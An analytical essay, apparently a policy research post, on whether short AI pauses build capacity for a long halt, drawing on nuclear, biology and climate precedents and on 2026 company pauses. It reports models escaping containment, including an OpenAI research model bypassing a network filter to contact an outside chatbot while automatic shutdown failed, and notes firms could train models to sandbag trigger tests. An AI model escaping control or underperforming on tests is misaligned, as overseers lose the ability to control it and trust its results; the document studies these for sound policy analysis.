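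Iran opened its workshops to inspectors in exchange for sanctions relief, and North Korea admitted inspectors in exchange for reactors and oil. Both shut the inspectors out when they thought the other side had stopped providing what it promised. An AI pause that relies on goodwill alone would probably give inspectors less access than Iran did, so the parties need to decide what each gets in return for granting access.

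Pauses advanced procedures most when work could not restart until the procedures were finished. In both biology cases, the people who wanted to resume had to help write the rules first. Governments could do the same by listing what they must complete during an AI pause, such as a first count of chips or a trial inspection at one data centre in each country. They would also need to set a final date, because any government that had agreed to a three-month pause would lose trust in it if it lasted 38 months.

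Iran is the only case where a freeze clearly and quickly gave foreign inspectors more capacity, and the inspectorate had already existed for decades. A short AI pause is likely to achieve more if governments set up a small inspectorate first.

### Why these cases may mislead

Six cases are too few to support firm conclusions, and they are not a fair sample. Historians write about freezes that held for a while or ended dramatically, and mostly leave out proposals that came to nothing, like the six-month AI pause proposed in 2023. Governments also tend to agree to a freeze when they are already inclined to cooperate, which makes freezes look more useful than they are.

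Conclusions about short freezes depend heavily on which case is chosen. Iran had also suspended enrichment a decade earlier, during talks with Britain, France and Germany, and had accepted stricter inspections in late 2003. The Arms Control Association's *Official Proposals on the Iranian Nuclear Issue, 2003-2013* includes an offer to continue that suspension for six months. The talks failed, and Iran stopped applying the stricter rules in early 2006. The same inspectors monitored both freezes, but only the later one led to a long agreement, mostly because the politics differed.

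Some of these cases may also give too pessimistic a picture. North Korea was unusually secretive and had probably cheated before the freeze began, and the United States and China may not behave the same way. The freeze should also be compared with what would have happened without it, which might have been a North Korean bomb several years sooner, or a war.

AI changes faster than the technologies in all of these cases. A five-kiloton explosion shook the ground just as hard in 1970 as in 1960, so seismologists could take ten years to improve their methods. Negotiators took almost 20 months to get from the interim Iran deal to the final one. Over that time, the number of chips needed for the training run in the earlier example would fall from 11,600 to about 600 if algorithms kept improving sixfold a year, or to about 2,100 at the slower rate.

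AI also differs from the earlier cases in who owns and funds it. In the nuclear cases, governments controlled the weapons and reactors, and in 2014 the US government could stop virology research by withholding grants. Private companies develop most frontier AI with investors' money, so officials would need legal powers over firms that can sue and lobby. Like the virologists, those firms would be unable to resume until a system of checks existed. They would push hard to get one finished, but they would favor the system that let them restart soonest, which might not be good enough for a long halt.

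## What the AI pauses of 2026 built, and what was built without pausing

Between June and December 2026, the US government held back models from two companies, OpenAI twice halted some of its most advanced training, and Anthropic postponed a training run and promised a short wait before using new models to build better ones. Each pause applied to a single American company, and none was part of an agreement between countries.

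| Stop | Dates | What stopped | Who could check | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government order to Anthropic | 12 June–1 July | Access to two models | Anyone, for public access | A precedent for using export controls |
| Limited release of GPT-5.6 | Until 9 July | Public access | Anyone, for public access | Some practice at testing before release |
| OpenAI's August halt | Two weeks | Reinforcement learning | OpenAI | Tighter security |
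| OpenAI's autumn halt | Late September–23 October | Training, evaluations and some use of its strongest models | OpenAI | No internet access during frontier training |
| Anthropic's pretraining delay | November to January | The start of one run | Anthropic, perhaps its evaluators | More staff on safety |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Announced 30 November | Using each new frontier model for capabilities research | Anthropic, perhaps its evaluators | Too early to tell |

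### The government's holds on new models

On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #77*, attribute the order to worries about the models' cyberattack abilities. They also report that OpenAI, at the government's request, first gave GPT-5.6 only to "trusted partners" to allow time for assessments. OpenAI released it to the public on 9 July.

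Both holds concerned access, and neither stopped the companies from training new models.

Still, officials learned that they could take a frontier model off the market without waiting for Congress. That is real enforcement capacity, and the Lawfare article calls the result a licensing system in practice. But as of early November the administration was refusing to release information about its testing framework (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, November 2026), so other governments can't learn much from the system and Beijing has little reason to trust its results.

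### OpenAI's two halts

In July an OpenAI agent attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, gave the attack as one reason to slow down. The other was early evidence that OpenAI's forthcoming Astra model might reach the company's "Critical" threshold for hacking ability. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company had paused frontier training and shifted resources to safety.

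The August halt lasted two weeks and covered reinforcement learning, the part of post-training in which a model practises tasks and learns from its scores. OpenAI also kept its largest planned run of this kind on hold, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026).

The autumn halt followed another escape. On 20 September an internal OpenAI research model found a gap in a network filter and used it to contact an outside chatbot for help with a research question. The company's monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and an employee acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

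Within a week, OpenAI had suspended training, evaluations and the use of its most capable models with tools. It said work would resume once it had validated its fixes and done more adversarial testing, in which staff try to break the defences. It also decided to abandon the escaped model's run and start a new one.

OpenAI announced on 23 October that it had resumed reinforcement learning and internal use, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. By then it had tightened security and barred internet access during frontier training. It also disclosed a flaw in widely used software, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

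As with the biology pauses, people who wanted to restart after these halts had to finish something first. That probably helps explain why the repairs took only about four weeks. But OpenAI chose the scope of each halt, set the conditions for restarting and judged that it had met them. The repairs made its models harder to let loose by accident. A long halt also needs a way for outsiders to confirm that a training run has stopped, which the repairs didn't provide.

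### Anthropic's delay and waiting period

Amodei announced on 30 November that Anthropic would begin pretraining its next model in January instead of November. The delay did not follow a particular incident. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from teams that advance capabilities to work such as alignment (making models behave as people intend). The delay will last longer if Amodei isn't satisfied with safety progress by January, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

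Outsiders had almost no chance to observe the start of this delay, because they heard about it when November was nearly over. In the comments on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), one person asked whether Anthropic might have finished pretraining some models and be moving on to their post-training, as it would have done anyway. Another thought a whistleblower would expose such a public deception. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, has staff inside Anthropic who are better placed to know than any commenter, but the public is mostly relying on the company's word.

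Anthropic promises that for 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research meant to improve future models' capabilities. It calls this waiting period an experiment.

annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, had described a way to check such a wait a few weeks earlier. The developer would send an auditor a hash of each checkpoint, or saved version of the model, before testing it. Staff could then use that checkpoint only for safety testing until a minimum period had passed, starting at 10 days and perhaps rising to 90. The wait might need to grow because some faults, such as those that appear when many agents work together, take longer to find.

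The hash fixes which model the waiting period covers, but the auditor would still need trustworthy logs from all of the company's chips to know that nobody used the model before the period ended.

annawang would let developers keep training during the wait. Blocking the next stage of training would give them a reason to submit fewer checkpoints for testing, and better algorithms would accumulate in the meantime. The proposal also has a soft spot. A new model family is covered only when one of its versions is substantially more capable than the last model to complete a wait, and the developer makes that judgement first. A penalty would apply if it later turned out to be wrong.

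### How much time these measures buy

Lifland estimated how much Anthropic's measures would delay more advanced AI. The six-week pretraining delay would push dangerous capabilities back by a median of only two or three days, though Lifland thinks this figure is slightly too low. A 14-day wait would delay them more if the company kept it up throughout the acceleration of AI research.

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, calculated the delay to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The table combines their results with Lifland's median estimates for two earlier milestones:

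| Waiting period | AI fully automates AI research (Lifland) | AI can do nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days | About 2 months (for 60–90 days) | 3.5–5 months (for 60–90 days) | 126 days |

The figures for the same wait differ mainly because they measure the lost time up to different milestones. Every new model has to wait again, so a company loses more time with each generation. The two estimates are consistent but not independent, because both come from the AI Futures Project's model of how AI development might accelerate.

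A wait delays research by less than its full length because researchers keep working with the best model they already have. Suppose each new model lets a company do research 1.8 times as fast as the previous one did. In a 14-day wait, researchers using the older model would do the work that takes 14 ÷ 1.8 ≈ 7.8 days with the new one, so they would lose about 6.2 days.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes that six more generations of Claude, Anthropic's model, separate the start of rapid self-improvement from the capability level he worries about. Losing 6.2 days per generation adds up to 37 days, the same as Gould and Bostock's estimate. The speed-up of 1.8 is invented to reproduce their figure, and their calculation is much more detailed, but the example shows how the delay can be less than half of the 84 days that six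 complete stops would cause.

Longer waits are also less efficient in Gould and Bostock's results, where each day of a 14-day wait delays superintelligence by about 2.6 days, compared with 2.1 for each day of a 60-day wait.

The pretraining delay does so little because it happens once and research continues during it. Anthropic's researchers can keep improving algorithms and post-training the models they have, so the January run will start with better methods than a November run would have had. OpenAI's autumn halt probably slowed its research more per week, because it also stopped staff from using the strongest models with tools.

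Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. This doesn't contradict Lifland, because a six-week delay to one model can be expensive for the company selling it while barely changing when somebody builds dangerous AI. Investors didn't seem alarmed by the potential cost, since Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, though other news may have contributed.

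The estimates for waiting periods probably overstate their effect. Lifland's 60-to-90-day case starts in January 2027 and applies the wait to every incremental improvement, whereas Anthropic has promised to apply its waiting period only to models that advance the frontier. A rival without a waiting period could also reach each milestone first.

Häggström compared AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 km/h. He first thought Amodei was proposing to slow to 50, but revised that to 85 after reading about the 14-day wait. This criticism is hard to answer if the aim is delay. Lifland sees another benefit, since Anthropic would be practising a technique that governments may later want to require for much longer. The practice will be far more useful if an auditor takes part.

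### What grew while development continued

In the autumn of 2026, outsiders gained more access to AI companies through arrangements that didn't involve a pause. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six METR employees access similar to that of its own staff. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions.

OpenAI followed in November. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each of which works inside the company within an agreed scope. The four groups publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

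METR has already used this kind of access to review Anthropic's internal data and interview its staff. It estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before, ABC News reported. METR's researchers believed that much of the increase came from AI's help. Officials would need to know this before deciding how urgently to slow down, and they would find it very hard to work out from product releases.

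Even so, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026). The company said publication could help other developers speed up. This trade-off would be much worse for Chinese inspectors in an American laboratory than for a willing host and a friendly evaluator in the same country.

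State laws advanced too. California already requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and New York will require the same from 1 January 2027, as The Paypers explained in *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). The Illinois law should create a body of trained auditors whether or not anyone pauses.

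| Part of a long halt | Progress in 2026 without a pause | Still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Finding chips | Nvidia's location checks for some overseas customers | A register covering both countries |
| Checking workloads | Small pilots, and evaluators inside two companies | Tests in large data centres against a hostile operator |
| Responding to a breach | State reporting and audit laws | Agreed penalties abroad, and a tested power to stop training |
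| Access between rivals | Talks and joint research papers | Foreign inspectors on site |

Business as usual may not explain all of this. OpenAI announced its assessors about three weeks after restarting training, so the halt may have influenced the terms. But Anthropic let METR's staff in before postponing its own training run. More likely, the summer's escapes and break-ins frightened companies and officials into taking several measures at once, including pauses.

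The counterfactual objection is therefore strong for checks within the United States. In the earlier model, every gain made without a pause raises *c*₀ and leaves less for a pause to add. The objection is weaker for an agreement with China, because the embedded evaluators answer to private organisations, work under terms each company negotiated, and give Beijing no access. Four more years of American audits could barely narrow that gap.

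### Building first or stopping first

Plans for a long halt differ over how much of the verification and enforcement system must be in place before the halt begins. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty would put much of it in place first, including trained inspectors and monitoring of the larger clusters. *Plan A* also builds the system in stages, with checks on inference before checks on training.

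Lifland recommends that companies publish audited compute accounts, which they could begin doing while training at full speed, but he also wants AI research to pause as soon as possible.

The proposals are compatible because they are meant for different audiences. In an American pause, the US government would mainly have to satisfy itself that its companies were complying. A binding deal with China would need evidence that the Chinese government could accept, and the accounts would begin to provide it. The accounts would also be worth having if the pause never happened.

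A strategy paper from RAND, an American research organisation, leaves open whether to pause at all. Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, summarises its advice in *Import AI 473* as spending money now to keep options open, because nobody knows which policy will prove best. The recommended investments include tools for locating compute, technology to verify possible agreements, officials with the expertise to regulate AI, and emergency plans. People who want to save the pause for later need much the same things.

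Amodei, who opposes a pause, has proposed laws that would make one much easier to impose. They would let the government use a defined administrative process to block the training or internal use of a model that presents an unacceptable risk. They would also create a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could lengthen substantially. By extending the wait, the agency could impose something close to a short pause on internal use without returning to Congress. Lifland supports the power to block models, but warns that disputed judgement calls are unavoidable while the science of risk assessment is so weak.

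Building verification and enforcement capacity before any pause is attractive because each piece is useful under several policies and nobody has to agree to stop. But nothing makes anyone finish the work. The first Illinois audits are more than a year away, and better algorithms will keep shrinking the clusters that inspectors have to find. Companies may also become less welcoming to evaluators who recommend something expensive.

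Pausing before building verification capacity gives everyone a reason to hurry, but the pause has to rely on whatever checks already exist. A government could easily use up its one chance at public support on a pause that inspectors aren't ready to learn from. For a pause between the United States and China, it seems clearly better to build a little capacity first, mainly by recruiting inspectors, agreeing on a few sites and preparing equipment, none of which requires years.

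### What only a stop can supply

A pause increases the pressure to finish outstanding work. OpenAI's autumn halt did this for its security repairs, and governments could do the same for verification by making a restart depend on a completed trial inspection. The year's incidents also created urgency, as do legal deadlines with penalties. A pause probably creates more pressure than either, but it has much greater drawbacks.

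Outsiders' access depends more on the terms of a pause than on the stop itself. METR gained access to Anthropic while the company was training as fast as ever, and OpenAI's August halt did not require it to admit outsiders. Between rival states, however, a stop may make a first visit by foreign inspectors easier to arrange, because the data hall would be idle.

A fixed baseline is harder to set while the quantities being measured keep changing. For a count of chips, the useful freeze is on deliveries and transfers rather than training, and none of the 2026 pauses froze deliveries or transfers.

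Measuring how capable models are raises a similar problem. In November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a newly pretrained model predicts text. Pachocki suggested that companies adopt common limits based partly on this number, and cross each one only when they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan (2026) responded with Anthropic's figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*.

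Two rival companies now publish their models' loss, which they used to keep secret, and they started doing so without a pause. But Kaplan points out that this measure doesn't account for reinforcement learning, so a company could hold its loss steady and still make its models much more capable. A pause that covered both pretraining and reinforcement learning would keep the models from changing while outside testers agreed on a fuller set of measurements. Without such a pause, the testers would have to keep testing new versions before they had settled their disagreements about the old ones.

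Practice at stopping and restarting is the clearest example of what only a stop can provide. OpenAI learned from a real escape that its automatic shutdown didn't work. Its autumn halt then lasted about four weeks, but repairs may have taken up most of that time, so the halt sets only a rough upper limit on how long a restart takes. A more precise figure would be useful because the threat to resume depends on a fast restart.

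Companies could get much of this practice from drills far shorter than a pause. A regulator could order each developer to stop its largest run for a day every three months, and measure how long the chips took to go idle and the run took to recover. The drills would take up four days a year, about 1% of training time. If an inspector from the other country were allowed to watch the power meter, the drill would also test a small part of verification.

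Participants in a drill have no advantage to protect, and the drill ends before anyone has much reason to cheat. It could reveal a broken shutdown system, but it couldn't show how Washington would respond if a Chinese company missed an inspection in the seventh week, or whether Beijing would restart early because of a rumour. Governments can learn that only during an agreed pause long enough that leaving becomes tempting.

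## Whether a successful short pause breeds complacency

A short pause could go as planned and still make a long halt less likely. If every party keeps its promise, inspectors find nothing wrong, and companies restart on the agreed date, politicians and the public might decide that AI is under control. The new inspectors may then never have a longer agreement to enforce.

The journalist Kelsey Piper raised this problem within days of the 2023 pause letter. In *Is it time for a pause?*, originally a post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, Piper (2023) wrote that she would slow AI down immediately if it were up to her, but she wasn't sure the letter's six-month pause would help. She thought an insufficient step might lead to larger ones, or it might "leave people misled about what it's going to take to solve the problem". She also feared that if companies went straight back to building stronger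 models, people would conclude that the pause had been for show.

Support could fall after a successful pause because people think the pause solved the problem, or because nothing bad happened and the danger now seems exaggerated. Politicians might also offer another short pause instead of a long halt. The evidence on these three possibilities comes from other fields, and some of it contradicts them.

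### Thinking the problem is solved

Campaigners against nuclear testing won a partial victory in September 1963, when the Senate approved the Partial Test Ban Treaty, and then their movement collapsed. *From Activism to Apathy* (Boyer, 1984) traces the decline in the United States. The share of Americans who named war, especially nuclear war, as the country's most urgent problem fell from 64% in 1959 to 16% by 1965. The Student Peace Union's conventions had attracted hundreds of delegates, but only 25 came in the spring of 1964, and the group disbanded.

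Meanwhile, testing continued underground. The United States carried out more tests in the five years after the treaty than in the five years before, and some of the weapons had fifty times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. (The comparison makes the treaty look worse than it was, because the earlier five years included the whole 1958–61 moratorium.)

Boyer thinks the treaty was only one cause. It gave an appearance of progress, and underground tests were much harder to picture than mushroom clouds. The government also promoted nuclear power as a benefit to mankind, and experts explained that large arsenals would deter anyone from using them. Then the Vietnam War drew the public's attention. In a 1969 poll that asked for the two or three most important national problems, 63% of Americans mentioned Vietnam and 2% mentioned nuclear war. Boyer also acknowledges that people had some reason to relax,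 since relations between the superpowers had improved.

The Vietnam War can't easily explain the first part of the decline. The student union collapsed almost a year before the war's major escalation in February 1965, and the editor of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* had noticed the changed mood by January 1964. He attributed the change to the treaty, the end of the Cuban missile crisis and signs of a thaw with Moscow. Peace Magazine's *How Disarmament Activists Saved the World from Nuclear War* adds that some activists were exhausted. Two polls taken six years apart can't separate these causes, but the treaty probably contributed to the decline.

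Concern held up much better during the earlier moratorium. In late 1959, about a year into it, 77% of Americans wanted it to continue. In May 1960, thousands of people attended a New York rally held by SANE, the largest group campaigning against tests, and about 5,000 of them marched to the United Nations. Concern lasted partly because fallout from earlier tests was still turning up in wheat and milk, and partly because the moratorium was plainly temporary, so campaigners still had something to win. A short AI pause would also be temporary, which makes it more like the moratorium than the treaty and is mildly encouraging for its supporters.

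The risk of complacency also depends on what the pause covers. If it stopped companies from releasing models but let them keep training, the public would see no new releases while capabilities kept advancing out of sight, much as nuclear weapons did after the 1963 partial test ban.

A survey experiment in Japan provides more direct evidence that a sense of progress can reduce support for further action. After the 2011 Fukushima disaster, Japan suspended most of its nuclear reactors, and many households joined a campaign to save electricity. About four years later, the political scientist Seth Werfel surveyed 12,000 people. Half ticked off the energy-saving steps they had taken, while the rest received only a description of the campaign, or nothing. According to Scientific American's *Small Steps to Save Energy Exhaust Political Will for Bigger Actions*, those who filled in the checklist were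 about 13% less likely to support a higher carbon tax and rated energy and the environment as a lower national priority.

Werfel reported in *Household behaviour crowds out support for climate change policy* (2017) that the effect was larger among people who had taken more steps. In another survey, he asked people about a single easy action, such as recycling something in the past week. Support for the tax fell by a statistically insignificant amount overall, but by 15% among people who thought recycling was important.

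*Crowding out*, from Landcare Research in New Zealand, reports a similar finding among 1,846 owners of small rural properties. Those who first read about the importance of saving energy and reducing waste at home were then less willing to support national climate policy for farming.

These people were thinking about their own efforts. An AI pause would require almost nothing of ordinary households, so few voters would feel they had done their share. Officials and company executives might well feel that way after months of difficult negotiations and lost income, and their willingness matters at least as much as voters' for a second agreement.

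### Nothing bad happened

A pause that passes without a disaster provides very little evidence about whether AI is dangerous. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that AI development carries a 2% risk of a visible disaster every three months, and a 50% chance that it carries none. Three months of full-speed development without a disaster should reduce their belief in the danger from 50% to 49.5%. Three quiet months during a pause that removes the risk shouldn't reduce it at all, because they would expect those months to be quiet either way.

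Many people won't reason like this. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), Dillon and Tinsley asked students, NASA staff and NASA contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions had led to a success, a failure or a near miss, in which only luck prevented a failure. Participants rated the manager about as highly after a near miss as after a success. In further experiments, people who knew about a near miss chose riskier options afterwards. They felt safer, though they had not necessarily lowered their estimate of the odds of failure.

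A pause differs from a near miss because luck may play no part in a pause that passes without incident. The experiments support the more modest claim that people judge a decision by its outcome and pay too little attention to the reasons for that outcome. After an uneventful pause, critics could say that campaigners had predicted a catastrophe that did not happen. Supporters would have to reply that the pause might have prevented it, which is hard to prove.

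*How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) found that people took more risks when they saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur, but became more careful when they saw it as a disaster that almost happened. After OpenAI's September escape, staff could have taken comfort from the monitoring system's quick alert, but they paid more attention to the failed shutdown.

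During a pause, inspectors will probably find problems such as chips missing from a register, a shutdown switch that doesn't work, or a log that nobody kept. If they publish these problems and explain what each could have led to, the pause will look less like three months in which nothing happened. Companies will want to keep some of the details secret, and a government may not want to admit that its own sites failed.

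### Settling for the easier policy

People may also drop a demanding policy because someone offers them a painless one. David Hagmann, Emily Ho and George Loewenstein tested this in six experiments published in 2019. They asked people whether they would introduce a carbon tax. In some versions, people could also choose a "nudge", a policy that steers behaviour without forcing or charging anyone. This nudge would sign households up for renewable electricity unless they opted out.

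| Comparison | People in it | Backed the tax without the nudge, or before considering it | Backed the tax with the nudge, or after considering it |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 201 | 70% | 55% |
| Repeat of the first experiment | 401 | 72% | 63% |
| Same, with the tax's costs stressed | 399 | 46% | 38% |
| Green nudge compared with an unrelated one | About 400 | 45% | 26% |
| Order of the questions changed | 409 | 61% | 43% |
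| Graduates of a public policy school | 321 | 76% | 59% |
| Test of ways to prevent the effect | 379 | 70% | 60% |

Support for the tax fell in all seven comparisons, though three of the differences were too small to be statistically significant on their own. The effect disappeared when the nudge concerned pensions instead of energy, so reluctance to back two policies at once doesn't explain it. The effect also appeared among policy graduates, more than half of whom had held jobs in which they influenced public policy. Many participants overrated the nudge, and on average they thought it would work about as well as the tax or better.

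Ghasemi, Almasi and colleagues (2025) did not find this pattern in *Exposure to individual climate solutions does not reduce support for systemic solutions*. In their first experiment, 303 Iranians and 308 Australian students rated ten climate policies. For some participants, eight of the ten were changes to individual behaviour, and for others eight were government measures. In the second experiment, about 625 members of the Australian public saw only individual measures, saw only government measures, or took a science quiz instead. Seeing mostly or only individual measures did not reduce support for government action in either country.

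The two sets of results are compatible because Ghasemi and colleagues showed people individual measures, whereas Hagmann's team asked people to decide on a cheap policy and an expensive one together. Hearing about an easy option may do little harm unless somebody offers it as an alternative to a harder one.

A short pause is a much bigger imposition than a nudge, and it resembles a long halt more than a nudge resembles a tax. The closest match to the nudges in these experiments may therefore be a smaller measure, such as Anthropic's 14-day wait. A legislator who made that wait compulsory could claim to have slowed AI down, although Gould and Bostock estimate that it would delay superintelligence by only 37 days. A successful short pause could later become a similar substitute for a long halt. If the pause was less of a burden than companies had feared, they might offer to repeat it every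 year in return for dropping the idea of a long halt.

In the earlier model, where a kept pause raised capacity from 0.3 to 0.4, political will could fall by a quarter before the gain disappeared. Support for the carbon tax fell by 12% to 42% of its starting level in the seven comparisons, and by more than a quarter in two of them. Answers to a survey about tax are a very rough guide to what governments would do about AI, but they suggest that complacency would usually reduce the gain from a good pause and only sometimes eliminate it.

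### When one step leads to another

Some early climate policies have also made later ones easier. Michael Pahle and colleagues described the general idea in 2018, drawing on Germany and California. A government can begin with policies that are popular or cheap enough to pass, and design them to remove obstacles to stricter ones. Subsidies for solar panels, for example, make clean power cheaper and create an industry that will lobby for more of it.

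There is some evidence that voters respond this way. Montfort et al. (2023) surveyed a representative sample of Swiss voters just before a referendum on a climate law in June 2021. Voters who thought they had benefited from earlier climate policies were more willing to accept higher carbon prices, especially among conservatives and people who didn't consider climate change a pressing issue. Voters in areas with more charging stations for electric cars were more willing to accept a carbon price on transport. But people who already like climate policy may judge past policies more kindly, and the Swiss narrowly rejected the law.

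The Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, is a stronger example. In 1987, governments agreed to halve the production of CFCs, chemicals then common in refrigerators and spray cans, by the late 1990s. This would not have been enough to stop the damage. In 1990 they agreed that rich countries would end production by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the deadline to 1996. Nobody seems to have treated the first agreement as enough.

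The negotiators of the Montreal Protocol planned for revisions. The protocol requires expert reviews at least every four years, and its members can vote to tighten the limits on chemicals it already covers without ratifying a new treaty. The 1963 test ban had neither feature. The parties promised in its preamble to keep negotiating an end to all tests, but they set no deadline for those talks.

Governments were also lucky with the ozone layer in ways they may not be with AI. Soon after the first agreement, scientists confirmed that CFCs were causing the hole over Antarctica, and manufacturers found profitable substitutes. In a long AI halt, the closest equivalent to those substitutes would be verification good enough to let data centres keep serving customers. A short pause that helped develop such verification would make a long halt cheaper and give companies that had already passed the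 checks less reason to fight the next agreement.

Katja Grace expects a successful pause to increase political will directly, because people who dislike AI but feel powerless would see that governments can stop it. The big rally during the nuclear moratorium fits her view. *We're not ready* expresses hope, with very low confidence, that even a weakly enforced ban would show other countries how serious the threat is and so encourage progress on enforcement.

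One reader of Grace's post questioned her starting point, since AI apps have topped the download charts for years. People can dislike what AI might do to the world and still enjoy using it. If Grace is right about people's sense of powerlessness, a pause should mobilise those who are already worried, but it is less clear why a pause would persuade anyone else.

### Covid as a rehearsal

Readers of Grace's post also argued about whether the Covid pandemic supports her claim. The pandemic left governments with faster vaccine production but stronger opposition to lockdowns. Some readers thought that people would also remember how to adapt, and that a deadlier virus would frighten them into cooperating.

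The readers mostly relied on personal impressions. One, who doubted that the pandemic had left governments better prepared, argued that a first attempt helps a second only if people come to believe that the first worked, was fair, and was worth the sacrifice.

*An empirically based dynamic approach to sustainable climate policy design* reports a representative survey of 3,306 Germans in which enforced limits on people's lifestyles provoked strong resistance because they restricted freedom. Even people who would have adopted the same habits by choice objected. An AI pause would mostly restrict companies, so fairness and cost should be less of a problem than they are for limits on lifestyles.

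Showing that a short AI pause worked would be harder than showing that Covid measures did. Covid patients filled hospitals, so people could at least argue about whether the measures had reduced how many there were. The benefits of a pause would be things like a chip register and a trained inspectorate, which few voters will ever see.

The reader who gave even odds on whether an early pause would help a later one was thinking of a "bad" pause, imposed while the immediate danger is low. If one country paused alone, China might catch up. In any case, powerful companies could point out, probably correctly, that the pause had done little to reduce risk. A pause agreed between the United States and China would largely avoid the problem of China catching up, but the companies' objection would remain. That objection is a reason to judge a short pause by what people build during it instead of by how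 much danger it averts.

### The fear that a pause never ends

Matthew Barnett had the opposite worry, that a temporary pause would become permanent. He thought an indefinite pause would be substantially worse than a brief one, and estimated a 10% to 50% chance that society would impose legal limits with no fixed end date that delayed the spread of advanced AI by more than ten years.

His main example is Germany. In March 2011, days after the Fukushima accident, the German government suspended a plan to keep its nuclear power stations open longer. It also took the oldest reactors offline for what was meant to be three months, but they never restarted. That summer parliament voted to close every reactor by 2022, and the last three shut in April 2023.

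Barnett thinks an AI pause could grow in the same way. Nobody can prove that a new model is safe, so a pause that requires proof before restarting will continue by default. Governments will also become more nervous about restarting the longer they wait, because capabilities could jump suddenly when they do. He argues that sustaining the pause for decades would probably require very intrusive surveillance and perhaps a world government.

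The German case is weaker evidence than it looks, because Germany already had a strong anti-nuclear movement and had passed a law in 2002 to phase out nuclear power. Angela Merkel's government had postponed the plant closures only a few months before Fukushima. The three-month suspension shows that a short pause can become permanent when political will is already high, but not that the pause created the will. Germany could also close its own reactors without having to check other countries' reactors.

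Companies would fight the first pause much harder if they expected it never to end, so the fear of a permanent pause could do harm even if it is exaggerated.

Guarding against both complacency and a permanent pause is also difficult. A firm end date reassures people who fear the pause will never end, but it also gives everyone a day to declare the job finished. A standing inspectorate keeps the work going, but one reader of Grace's post warned that a regulator whose only job is to prevent harm has no reason ever to let a technology proceed.

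### Guarding against complacency

Nobody has tested a remedy for complacency on an AI pause, so the evidence again comes from climate policy. The most useful result is from the last experiment by Hagmann's team. Among people who considered the nudge first, 60% went on to support the carbon tax, compared with 72% of those who were also told how little the nudge would reduce emissions. Support for the nudge itself was similar, at 79% among those who were told this and 82% among those who weren't.

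Governments could therefore be frank about how little a short pause would achieve. Raimi (2021), in *How to encourage pro-environmental behaviors without crowding out public support*, similarly recommends presenting small actions as steps towards a larger goal. Before the pause, governments could publish a list of what it should produce, such as declarations covering all clusters above 100 H100 equivalents, one trial inspection in each country, and a measured restart time for each company. They could also list what it won't produce, such as a reliable way to check permitted training.

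An outside body should score the results, because governments would be tempted to set easy targets and announce that they had met them. But if the targets are ambitious, opponents could cite every missed one as proof that pausing doesn't work.

A standing inspectorate would depend less on the public mood, much as Project Vela outlasted public concern about nuclear weapons. Inspectors who kept working after an AI pause could update the chip register and report new problems. But they could not make a government agree to a long halt, and a legislature that had lost interest might cut their budget.

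A fixed review date is useful only if something happens on it, so the parties could set a different default for each part of the agreement. The stop on training would end on that date unless everyone voted to extend it, while inspections would continue unless somebody formally ended them. Companies would then know when they could restart, and politicians would have to dismantle the inspectorate deliberately rather than let it lapse by forgetting about it. It would also help to limit inspectors to checking and reporting between pauses, so that they couldn't prolong a stop themselves.

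The parties could also agree in advance on what would trigger the next pause, so that it wouldn't depend on another wave of public alarm. Possible triggers include a model escaping its developer's control, a failed inspection that nobody can explain, or a model passing an agreed test of dangerous ability. Piper's ideal was a series of such pauses, in which developers would make models slightly bigger, then stop to test them before going further.

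Triggers have weaknesses, since companies could train models to do badly on the test and a government that was ahead might dispute the result. People may also treat a trigger that hasn't gone off as proof that AI is safe, even if the test is out of date. Inspectors would need to revise the tests regularly, and the parties would have to let them, even when a stricter test might stop their own companies first.
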